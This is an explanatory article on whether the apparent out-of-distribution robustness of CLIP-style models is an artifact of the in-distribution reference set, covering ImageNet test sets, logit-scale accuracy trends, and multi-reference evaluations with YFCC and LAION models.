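# Are gains in effective robustness an artifact of the in-distribution test set?

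## What it means to beat the accuracy trend

Effective robustness measures how well an image classifier handles unfamiliar kinds of images, after allowing for how well it handles familiar ones. A classifier is a program that assigns each image a class, such as "payphone" or "rocking chair", from a fixed list. Its developers train it on example images and then measure its accuracy, the percentage of new images it labels correctly. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on a test set with the same classes but images of another kind or source, such as sketches instead of photographs.

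Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is usually lower than in-distribution accuracy, often by a lot. Some models lose less accuracy than others, and for several years researchers have tried to find out which ones and why. But a better classifier tends to do better on every test set, so a high score on a test set of sketches may show only that the model is good in general.

### ImageNet and five harder test sets

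Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, many of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Researchers usually report accuracy on its validation set, which in practice serves as the test set. Five OOD test sets share its classes, or some of them:

- ImageNet-V2 is the mildest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could, down to the labelling instructions, and gathered 10,000 new photographs.
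- ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built it to match the validation set in classes and size.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions (paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, tattoos and so on) of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, point out that ImageNet's annotators had orders to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."
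- *ObjectNet* contains photographs of real objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 real images that fooled one particular classifier. The team behind *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) downloaded a large pool of images and threw out those that a ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet model, labelled correctly.

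When a test set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, researchers usually compute ImageNet accuracy on those classes alone, so that the two accuracies are comparable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still does this for ImageNet-R, and also restricts the model's answers to that test set's 200 classes.

### The trend

Recht and colleagues found that a wide range of ImageNet models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on a new test set, ImageNet-V2, than on the original, even though the photographs in both came from the same website and the same period. AlexNet, an early network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model of the day dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies followed a straight line, with accuracy on the new set equal to about 1.11 times accuracy on the old set, minus 20.2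 points.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, extended the exercise to 204 ImageNet models and many more test sets. They fitted the line only to the 78 "standard" models, which were trained only on ImageNet's training set and without special effort to make them robust. ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly (an r² of 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit) and ObjectNet accuracy nearly as well (0.95). On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter its images scored close to chance, while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single straight line doesn't fit this pattern, so later studies often leave ImageNet-A out.

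This fitted line is the accuracy trend, and it changes how to interpret a good OOD score. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models. One scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one; the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two test sets, while the first model's drops only 5. Ranking models by OOD accuracy would favor the second because it is better at classifying ordinary images.

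### The definition

The remedy is to measure how far a model lies above the line. The test set on the horizontal axis is called the reference set, and a model's accuracy on it is used to predict its accuracy under distribution shift. In nearly all the early work, the reference set is ImageNet's validation set.

The line is straightest when both accuracies are on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x (as a fraction) with

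logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 1.10 and 90% becomes 2.20. The scale stretches both ends, so going from 90% to 95% covers 0.75 units, while going from 50% to 55% covers only 0.20. This is appropriate because halving a small error rate is usually harder than slightly reducing a large one. The scale also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, unlike a line through raw percentages. For example, the ImageNet-V2 line above would predict a negative accuracy for any model below about 18% on ImageNet.

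The function expit undoes the logit and turns the result back into an accuracy. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the prediction for a model with reference accuracy x is

predicted OOD accuracy = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where the slope w and the offset b come from a linear regression on the baseline models. Then

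effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy,

in percentage points. Because only one reference set enters the formula, this is a single-reference evaluation ("single-ID" in the literature).

Suppose w = 1 and b = −0.6. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet has odds of 3 to 1 and a logit of 1.10. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.50, and expit(0.50) is 62.2%, the accuracy the trend predicts on the shifted set. If the model scores 68% there, its effective robustness is +5.8 points. If it scores 62.2%, its effective robustness is zero, even though its accuracy has fallen by almost 13 points, because the trend predicts a loss of that size. On the same line, the 80% model from the earlier pair has an effective robustness of +6.3 points, and the 90% model has −7.2.

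A model can have positive effective robustness without being useful. A training method can lower accuracy on both test sets and still leave the model above the trend line, if predicted OOD accuracy falls more than actual OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist deliberate tampering with pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but negative relative robustness.

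Before 2021, hardly anything made ImageNet models beat the accuracy trend on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Of the 204 models, 86 used some technique intended to make them robust, but these techniques gave little or no improvement on either test set. The main exceptions were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and their gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, and a network trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1. Extra data didn't reliably help, as one model trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the trend.

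### CLIP's claim

In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. For each image, the model had to pick the matching caption from 32,768 candidates. A model trained this way can classify images without seeing a labelled example of the task. To sort dogs from cats, it compares how well the image fits "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". This is called zero-shot classification, and it let OpenAI test CLIP on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training labels.

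The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier. Their scores on the five OOD test sets were very different.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP, zero-shot (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
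| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

In a conference talk, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues begin with the same five gains, in rounded figures, and set out to explain them. Each gain is the gap between two models' scores, not a model's distance from a fitted line. The distinction makes almost no difference on ImageNet-V2, where the line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts 64.4% for a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and the ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. The 74-point gain on ImageNet-A deserves less weight than the others because the makers of that test set chose images that a close relative of the ResNet-101 misclassified.

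Even without ImageNet-A, these numbers are far larger than the one or two points that training on a billion Instagram images had added on ImageNet-V2. In its announcement, *CLIP*, OpenAI reported that the model narrows the "robustness gap", the distance between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, by up to 75%. It argued that ordinary models, unlike CLIP, "cheat" by training for the benchmark, like a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, and that this inflates their benchmark scores.

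### Where the gain comes from

CLIP differed from an ImageNet classifier in too many ways for a comparison of the two to isolate the cause of its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes in turn: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the wording of the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss (the training objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart).

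Training set size was the easiest explanation to dismiss, since Taori and colleagues had already trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet and found that they became less accurate but stayed on the trend line. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on those images with the text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models.

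They also ran the reverse experiment on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, keeping the images and removing nearly all of the language. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it as a plain classifier on the roughly 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Changing the prompt or the loss function had little effect, and they concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of the gain. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) later found the same pattern in a larger group of models. Zero-shot CLIP models trained on any of several web collections were the most robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet images were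 not robust.

The evidence against captions as the cause is good, because both sides of the comparison used the same images. The effect of the training distribution is less clear. All of these comparisons use ImageNet as the reference set, and a new training distribution changes both what the model learns and how closely ImageNet resembles its training data.

### Two ways to land above the line

A model can lie above the trend because its OOD accuracy is high or because its reference accuracy is low. ImageNet classifiers are tested on reference images that went through the same selection and labelling as their training data, whereas CLIP's training data did not go through that process. If this match raises reference accuracy by several points, then CLIP and the ResNet-101 are not equally able even though both score 76.2%, and the line, fitted only to ImageNet classifiers, predicts too low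 an OOD accuracy for CLIP.

OpenAI's own test of the cheating explanation fits this reading fairly well. When its researchers fitted a simple classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points, while average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve. OpenAI took this as a sign that benchmark training inflates benchmark scores, but it also shows how much the measured gap depends on the horizontal axis. On the constructed line above, a model that stays at 68% on the shifted set while its ImageNet accuracy rises from 75% to 85% goes from +5.8 points of effective robustness to −7.7, even though it handles unfamiliar images no differently.

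A handicap on the reference set probably cannot explain all of CLIP's advantage. The best model in the 2020 collection that had trained only on ImageNet scored 57.8% on ImageNet-R, 31 points below CLIP, and those raw scores do not depend on the reference set. But ImageNet-R consists of renditions, and a large web collection may contain the drawings and paintings that ImageNet's annotators had to leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues and Taori and colleagues both raised this concern about the Instagram models before CLIP appeared.

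That suspicion applies less to ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, and the choice of reference set matters more for them. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with YFCC models on ImageNet-V2 and found that the group that looks more robust changes when a YFCC test set replaces ImageNet as the reference. Because ImageNet's test set matches the training data of ImageNet classifiers but not CLIP's, it is unclear whether the gap between CLIP and the trend line measures robustness or this mismatch.

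## ImageNet and YFCC models judged by two reference sets

OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private, so outsiders can't draw a test set from the same source and check whether CLIP still looks robust with that set as the reference. Shi and colleagues therefore used smaller models with public training data. They trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M, the captioned Flickr images that Fang and colleagues had used, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet group included ordinary classifiers and CLIP models trained on captions such as "A photo of a payphone", made by inserting the class name into a template. The main difference between the groups was therefore their training images.

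The first comparison tested 36 ImageNet models and 13 YFCC models, with ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. When Shi and colleagues plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, each group followed its own straight line, and the YFCC line was higher except among very inaccurate models. Fang and colleagues had found the same pattern and attributed it to a more robust training distribution. Shi and colleagues then plotted the same ImageNet-V2 scores against accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, and the ImageNet line was higher over most of the range. In both plots, the group that looked more robust had training data that did not match the reference set.

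Swapping the reference set has a weaker effect on the results for ImageNet-R, the set of renditions. YFCC models look more robust there when ImageNet is the reference, but the two groups look about equal when YFCC is the reference.

### Why a mismatched reference set inflates robustness

A model usually does a little better on test images from its own training source than its general ability suggests, because the training and test images come from the same people and website and were selected by the same rules. The model has no such advantage on another source's test set, so using that set as the reference lowers its predicted OOD accuracy without changing its actual OOD accuracy.

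A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Let x be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the YFCC test set, and suppose that every model, whatever its training data, obeys

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.5 · logit(x) + 0.5 · logit(y) − 0.5.

In this world no model is more robust than any other, since accuracy on ImageNet and YFCC fully determines OOD accuracy. Model A was trained on ImageNet and scores 75% there and 66.8% on YFCC. The logits are 1.10 and 0.70, so the formula gives 0.55 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.40, or an OOD accuracy of 59.8%. Model B was trained on YFCC and scores 66.8% on ImageNet and 75% on YFCC. Its OOD accuracy is also 59.8%.

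Now suppose that all ImageNet models share model A's advantage of 0.4 logits on their own test set, so that logit(y) = logit(x) − 0.4. Substituting this into the formula gives

logit(OOD accuracy) = logit(x) − 0.7.

A researcher who tested only ImageNet models would find this accuracy trend. For model B's ImageNet logit of 0.70, the trend predicts a logit of 0, or 50.0% accuracy. Model B scores 59.8%, so it appears to have 9.8 points of effective robustness. With YFCC as the reference set, the same calculation makes model A appear to have those 9.8 points instead.

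| | Model A (trained on ImageNet) | Model B (trained on YFCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 75.0 | 66.8 |
| Accuracy on YFCC (%) | 66.8 | 75.0 |
| Actual OOD accuracy (%) | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Effective robustness, ImageNet as reference | 0 | +9.8 |
| Effective robustness, YFCC as reference | +9.8 | 0 |
| Effective robustness, both as references | 0 | 0 |

The apparent gain also depends on how accurate the models are. A gap of 0.4 logits equals almost 10 points when the predicted accuracy is 50%, but only 2.3 points when it is 5%. The same mismatch will therefore look small when averaged over many models with low accuracy.

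Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues don't think the reference set has to match the training data. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), they trained CLIP models on six collections of captioned images and used ImageNet as the reference for all of them. They argue that "in-distribution" has no clear meaning for a model trained on general web data. Instead they treat robustness as consistency between two related test sets, because a shift that doesn't reduce people's accuracy shouldn't reduce an ideal model's either. By that standard model B is more robust, since it loses 7.0 points between ImageNet and the OOD set while model A loses 15.2. The definition is coherent, and applying it doesn't require knowing what a model was trained on. But model B's smaller loss comes entirely from its lower score on ImageNet, so someone who needs a classifier for the shifted images has no reason to prefer it.

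### Fitting a plane

Shi and colleagues instead predict OOD accuracy from accuracy on both reference sets, ImageNet and YFCC, at once. This is a multi-reference evaluation ("multi-ID" in the literature).

1. **Label some YFCC images.** YFCC has no class labels, but many of its images carry tags that the photographers added. Shi and colleagues searched the tags for ImageNet class names and labelled an image only if exactly one class matched. For each class with at least 100 labelled images they set 50 aside for testing and kept these out of the training data. This produced a test set of 22,550 images in 451 classes.
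2. **Keep only the shared classes.** Each accuracy in the comparison covers only classes that appear in all the test sets involved.
3. **Train models with a wide spread of accuracies.** Some models trained on a random 5% to 50% of one dataset. Others trained on mixtures, with a fraction λ of one dataset and 1 − λ of the other, where λ was 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. Shi and colleagues discarded models that scored below 5% on ImageNet. The final collection had 103 models: 36 trained on ImageNet, 13 on YFCC and 54 on mixtures.
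4. **Fit the baseline.** The predicted OOD accuracy is

   β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

   with the weights w_x and w_y and the offset b chosen by ordinary least squares. On the logit scale this is a plane above the two reference accuracies, where the single-reference method has a line above one.
5. **Check the fit and read off the residuals.** A model's effective robustness is its actual OOD accuracy minus β(x, y), in percentage points.

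R² and mean absolute error measure how well the baseline plane fits the models. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the plane accounts for. The mean absolute error is the models' average distance from the plane, whether above or below it. A group of models can have an average effective robustness of zero and still have a large mean absolute error if some models are far above the plane and others are far below it.

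The mixtures matter because models trained on a single source fall along two lines, one for each source, with no models in between. Nguyen and colleagues had already found that changing the proportions of two caption datasets in the training data moves the accuracy trend smoothly from that of one source to that of the other. Shi and colleagues also fitted the plane without the mixtures. It then predicted the mixed models' accuracy almost as well as before on three of the OOD sets. On ImageNet-V2, for example, the mean absolute error for these models was 0.71 points without them in the fit and 0.64 with them. On ObjectNet it was 1.73 without them and 0.95 with them, so the models trained on one source predicted the mixtures poorly there.

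The method assumes that ImageNet and YFCC photographs resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD images. This is easy to accept for sketches but less obvious for ImageNet-V2, a close copy of ImageNet that may well resemble it more than YFCC does.

### How much of the YFCC gain remains

The plane fits better than the line on all four OOD test sets. (Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A.)

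| OOD test set | R², ImageNet only | Mean absolute error, ImageNet only (points) | R², both references | Mean absolute error, both references (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.990 | 1.44 | 0.999 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 2.55 | 0.965 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 1.56 | 0.945 | 1.31 |
| ObjectNet | 0.903 | 2.60 | 0.936 | 1.98 |

Some improvement was certain in advance, because a least-squares fit can't get worse when it gains a second predictor. The size of the improvement is more informative, and it varies a lot across test sets. The second reference set accounts for about nine-tenths of the variation that ImageNet accuracy leaves unexplained on ImageNet-V2, about seven-tenths on ImageNet-R, a third on ObjectNet, and only a quarter on ImageNet-Sketch.

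Effective robustness is usually defined relative to an accuracy trend fitted to ImageNet models alone, but Shi and colleagues fitted their single-reference line to all 103 models, so it runs between the two groups. In the constructed example, a line midway between the two families would put model A at −4.7 points and model B at +4.9, whereas the conventional line puts them at 0 and +9.8. The difference between the groups' averages is therefore more informative than either average alone.

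| OOD test set | ImageNet models, one reference | YFCC models, one reference | Gap | ImageNet models, two references | YFCC models, two references | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.23 | +1.69 | 2.92 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.80 | +3.44 | 6.24 | −0.41 | +1.07 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −1.25 | +1.90 | 3.15 | +0.14 | +0.89 | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet | −0.99 | +3.32 | 4.31 | +0.74 | +1.27 | 0.53 |
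| Average | −1.57 | +2.59 | 4.16 | +0.07 | +0.77 | 0.70 |

The YFCC models' average effective robustness falls from 2.59 points to 0.77. The gap between the groups falls from 4.16 points to 0.70, so about five-sixths of the YFCC models' apparent advantage disappears. On ImageNet-V2, all of it disappears. The largest remaining gap, about 1.5 points, is on ImageNet-R, which fits the earlier observation that changing the reference set did not reverse the order of the groups there.

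On ObjectNet the YFCC models are still 1.27 points above the plane, but this is weak evidence that they are robust. The ImageNet models are also above the plane, by 0.74 points, while the mixed models are 0.60 points below it. The most likely explanation for this pattern is that the true surface is curved, which would also explain why the plane predicted the mixtures badly when they weren't in the fit. Individual ImageNet models also scatter widely on ObjectNet, with a standard deviation of 4.14 points around their average, so the half-point difference between the YFCC and ImageNet groups means little.

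Shi and colleagues conclude that all these models have similar effective robustness. The results for YFCC and these four test sets mostly support this conclusion, although a plane with a reference set for each group can hide some real difference between the groups. This objection is stronger for models trained on the web collection LAION.

The second reference set also changes the ranking of models within a group. Shi and colleagues ranked the YFCC models by the plane and by a line that uses only the YFCC test set as a reference. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings agreed well on ImageNet-R (0.85) and ImageNet-Sketch (0.72), poorly on ObjectNet (0.26) and hardly at all on ImageNet-V2 (0.03). The ImageNet-V2 figure is probably mostly noise, since the YFCC models' effective robustness under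 the plane varies by only about half a point there. Shi and colleagues recommend the plane for comparing models with different training data, but not as a replacement for the single-reference method when all the models share one training set.

### Models that were not in the fit

A baseline should also work for models that were not used to fit it. Shi and colleagues downloaded two groups of CLIP models that other researchers had trained on YFCC. One came from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and the other from a 2022 project by Norman Mu and colleagues.

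| OOD test set | OpenCLIP, one reference | OpenCLIP, two references | CLIP by Mu et al., one reference | CLIP by Mu et al., two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +3.95 | −0.33 | +4.95 | −0.83 |
| ImageNet-R | +8.98 | +3.12 | +6.54 | −1.86 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +5.32 | +2.49 | +0.58 | −4.16 |
| ObjectNet | +5.68 | −0.22 | +9.32 | +1.49 |
| Average | +5.98 | +1.26 | +5.35 | −1.34 |

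With ImageNet as the only reference, both groups look twice as robust as the 13 YFCC models in the fit, probably because many of those 13 were trained on a fraction of the data and were too inaccurate for the mismatch to add many points. With two references, most of the gain disappears here as well: the average drops from 5.98 to 1.26 points for OpenCLIP and from 5.35 to −1.34 for the models by Mu and colleagues. This is better evidence for the plane than its higher R², because these models were not used to fit it.

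Some of the predictions behind these averages are poor, though. For the models by Mu and colleagues, the line was off by an average of 1.49 points on ImageNet-Sketch and the plane by 4.16, so adding YFCC accuracy made the prediction worse. These models and those by Shi and colleagues also fall on opposite sides of the plane on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and they are almost 7 points apart on ImageNet-Sketch, even though both groups are CLIP models trained on YFCC images. Something other than the training source must account for that difference, perhaps the training recipe or the type of network, since the models by Mu and colleagues are vision transformers and those by Shi and colleagues are ResNets. A residual of two or three points for a single model on these test sets is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

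Shi and colleagues also tested models with additional training steps, called SLIP and WiSE-FT, and some of those kept larger gains.

### How reliable are the automatic labels?

Repeating this exercise requires building a reference set from captions, and choices such as which text to search affect the result. Fang and colleagues compared the options on the ImageNet images whose original Flickr text they had recovered. Tags contained the name of the correct class for 73.8% of the images, titles for 51.6% and descriptions for 28.9%. Searching tags alone would therefore miss about a quarter of the images.

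A label can be wrong even when the class name appears in the image's text. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared labels from text matching with the true labels of images in 100 ImageNet classes. Labels from tags were correct 87% of the time, and 58% of all the images got a correct label this way. Labels from titles were correct more often (94%), but only 49% of the images got a correct one. Searching titles, tags and descriptions together gave labels that were correct 89% of the time and covered 72% of the images.

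These figures are probably optimistic for YFCC, because ImageNet's annotators had already confirmed that each of those images shows the object it is labeled with, and nobody has done this for YFCC. Feuer and colleagues also tried text matching on images from OpenImages, which also have Flickr captions but had not been filtered this way for their dataset. The best method labeled less than 10% of them correctly. Most of the failures may be images that received no label, so this doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong, but it does suggest that people often post a photograph without naming what is in it.

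Labeling rules also differ in how they treat a caption that names two classes, such as Feuer and colleagues' example of one that mentions both an elephant and a zoo. A strict rule discards the image, a single-class rule picks one of the labels, and a multi-class rule keeps both. Shi and colleagues used the strict rule, whereas the 87% figure for tags comes from the single-class rule. The strict rule avoids some wrong labels, but it presumably also removes cluttered scenes, which would make the reference set easier than the data it is supposed to represent.

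Label noise can change effective robustness because it doesn't lower every model's logit by the same amount. If it did, the offset b would absorb the drop. Suppose 13% of the labels are wrong and no model ever predicts the wrong label that an image carries. A model with a true accuracy of 40% then scores 34.8%, a loss of 0.22 logits, while a model with a true accuracy of 75% scores 65.3%, a loss of 0.47. Noise of this kind lowers the best models' logits most and bends the trend. Label noise may also favor one group of models, because a model trained on YFCC captions could learn some of the same mistakes that the tags contain, and the reference set would then count those mistakes as correct answers.

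The noise also varies by class. For a later dataset, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, searched Flickr for images of individual classes and checked the results by hand. The share of correct images ranged from about a quarter for some classes to all of them for others. Dog breeds tended to be the subject of the photograph, while mashed potato tended to be in the background. The team labelled more than 50,000 new images themselves. A YFCC reference set has 22,550 images, less than half that number, so a small research group could check one by hand. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would be better, but argue that the automatic ones already give reasonable results. The close fit on ImageNet-V2 supports their argument, since a very noisy reference set would be unlikely to have reduced the error there to half a point.

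### Which classes survive

Requiring 100 labelled images per class removes 549 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and not at random. When Fang and colleagues searched the titles and descriptions in YFCC-15M for class names, they could label 1,694,125 images in 953 classes. The most common class had 280,351 images, about a sixth of the total, and the rarest had one. The 47 classes with no images included the Entlebucher Sennenhund (a Swiss dog breed), the slide rule, and both "crane bird" and "construction crane", presumably because people just write "crane" for either.

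The remaining classes are therefore mostly things that many people photograph and call by their usual name. A finding that ImageNet and YFCC models are equally robust applies to those classes and is little evidence about rare dog breeds or laboratory equipment. The smaller OOD sets are left with even fewer classes. If the 113 classes in ObjectNet are kept at the same rate as ImageNet's classes overall, only about 50 of them remain in the comparison.

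Taking 50 images from every class also makes the reference set balanced, like ImageNet's validation set, although the YFCC training data is far from balanced. A YFCC model may have been trained on thousands of times more images of one class than of another, yet both classes count equally in its reference accuracy. The reference set matches YFCC in the kind of photographs it contains but not in how often each class appears, so it is only approximately in-distribution even for YFCC models.

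### More than two training sources

In principle, the method extends to any number of training sources, with each new source adding one reference set and one weight to the formula. Shi and colleagues did not try this because a good fit would require many more models. Their comparison of two sources used 54 mixed models. Comparing ImageNet with all six caption datasets that Nguyen and colleagues studied would involve seven sources and 21 possible pairs, so 54 mixtures per pair would require 1,134 models. A sparser design would probably be enough, but each model would still need to be trained from scratch. Each additional reference set can also remove more classes from the comparison.

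The method also can't be used on many models, because researchers must know what a model trained on and be able to draw test images from the same source. This excludes OpenAI's own CLIP models, whose scores started the debate. The YFCC results show that a mismatched reference set can produce an apparent gain of several points in models of the same type, but they cannot show how much of the original CLIP's much larger gain comes from such a mismatch.

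In a later paper, *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), a different team whose first author is also called Shi, object that the multi-reference method takes several evaluation runs. They keep ImageNet as the only reference set but replace accuracy with a measure of how bad a model's mistakes are. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges ImageNet's classes in a tree, where an ostrich and a crane share the branch for birds, while an ostrich and a lion share only a higher branch. For each wrong answer, the measure is the distance from the correct class up to the lowest branch it shares with the predicted class. A model that mistakes ostriches for cranes therefore scores better than one that mistakes them for lions, even if both are wrong equally often.

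The team tested 36 ImageNet classifiers and 39 models trained on images and text. Across all 75 models, ImageNet accuracy barely predicted accuracy on sketches (an R² of 0.08) or renditions (0.02), because the two families follow separate trends. The severity of mistakes on ImageNet was a much better predictor, with an R² of 0.82 on sketches, 0.78 on renditions and 0.92 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, however, severity was a much worse predictor than accuracy, with an R² of 0.34 compared with 0.96.

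This measure takes little compute and works for models with private training data. But *LCA-on-the-Line* uses ImageNet as the reference for every model, and its measure, unlike the plane, does not correct for the advantage that ImageNet classifiers have there. The single trend through both families shows that models which make milder mistakes on ImageNet also do better on sketches, but not whether this is because they generalize well or because they saw sketches in training.

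## LAION models and the gain on sketches and renditions

LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, as many as OpenAI used to train CLIP. The pairs come from across the web, and no human annotator checked which kinds of images were included. Shi and colleagues repeated their YFCC comparison with LAION-15M, a random sample of 15 million of these pairs. They trained the same two networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, on about the same number of images, so most of the difference between the YFCC and LAION results should come from the data. The new comparison includes 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures of the two.

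LAION images have no tags, so the team searched the whole caption for ImageNet class names. They kept the other rules the same and got a LAION test set of 20,400 images in 408 classes. None of these rules requires a photograph, so a cartoon captioned "goldfish birthday card" would count as a goldfish.

### The gain disappears

With ImageNet as the only reference set, the fitted line predicts accuracy well on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet but very poorly on the other two test sets. Adding accuracy on LAION as a second reference removes almost all of that error.

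| OOD test set | R², ImageNet only | Mean absolute error, ImageNet only (points) | R², both references | Mean absolute error, both references (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 1.33 | 0.999 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 9.23 | 0.982 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 7.90 | 0.937 | 2.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 2.88 | 0.906 | 2.38 |

The second reference set accounts for 98% of the variation that ImageNet accuracy leaves unexplained on ImageNet-R, and 91% on ImageNet-Sketch. On ObjectNet it accounts for only 38%, about the same as in the YFCC comparison.

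The effective robustness of the LAION models falls from an average of 5.96 points to zero.

| OOD test set | ImageNet models, one reference | LAION models, one reference | Mixed models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, two references | Mixed models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.21 | +1.42 | +0.65 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | +9.48 | +6.01 | −0.54 | −0.65 | +0.56 |
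| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | +8.71 | +5.99 | −0.72 | −1.10 | +1.04 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | +4.24 | +0.63 | +1.14 | +1.77 | −1.01 |
| Average | −5.05 | +5.96 | +3.32 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.16 |

The zero is partly due to cancellation, since the LAION models are 1.77 points above the plane on ObjectNet and slightly below it on the other three test sets. Their advantage over ImageNet models on ObjectNet is small, because the ImageNet models are also 1.14 points above the plane. The mixed models are below it, as they were in the YFCC comparison, so the true surface is probably curved here too. On ImageNet-Sketch the pattern is reversed, and both single-source groups are below the plane while the mixtures are above it. These departures are small compared with the gains that disappeared.

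The plane is less useful for ranking LAION models against each other. Shi and colleagues compared its ranking of the 14 models with the ranking from a line that uses only the LAION test set. The two rankings agree on 75 of the 91 pairs of models on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet (Kendall's τ = 0.65), but disagree on most pairs on ImageNet-Sketch (τ = −0.27) and ImageNet-V2 (τ = −0.49). With so few models, the Sketch figure could easily be chance, and on ImageNet-V2 the models lie so close to the plane that their order hardly matters.

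### Why a single line fits so badly

Within each group of models, ImageNet accuracy is a good predictor of accuracy on renditions. The overall R² is only 0.216 because Shi and colleagues again fitted one line to all the models, and here the groups differ greatly in accuracy on renditions at the same ImageNet accuracy.

A constructed example shows how far this alone can lower R². Two equally large groups of models cover the same range of ImageNet accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Each group falls exactly on its own line with a slope of 1, and the second line is 1.9 logits above the first. The best single line runs halfway between them, 0.95 logits from every model. It explains a variance of 0.5² = 0.25 and leaves 0.95² = 0.90 unexplained, so R² is 0.25 / 1.15, or 0.22. Adding any variable that distinguishes the two groups to the formula raises R² to 1.

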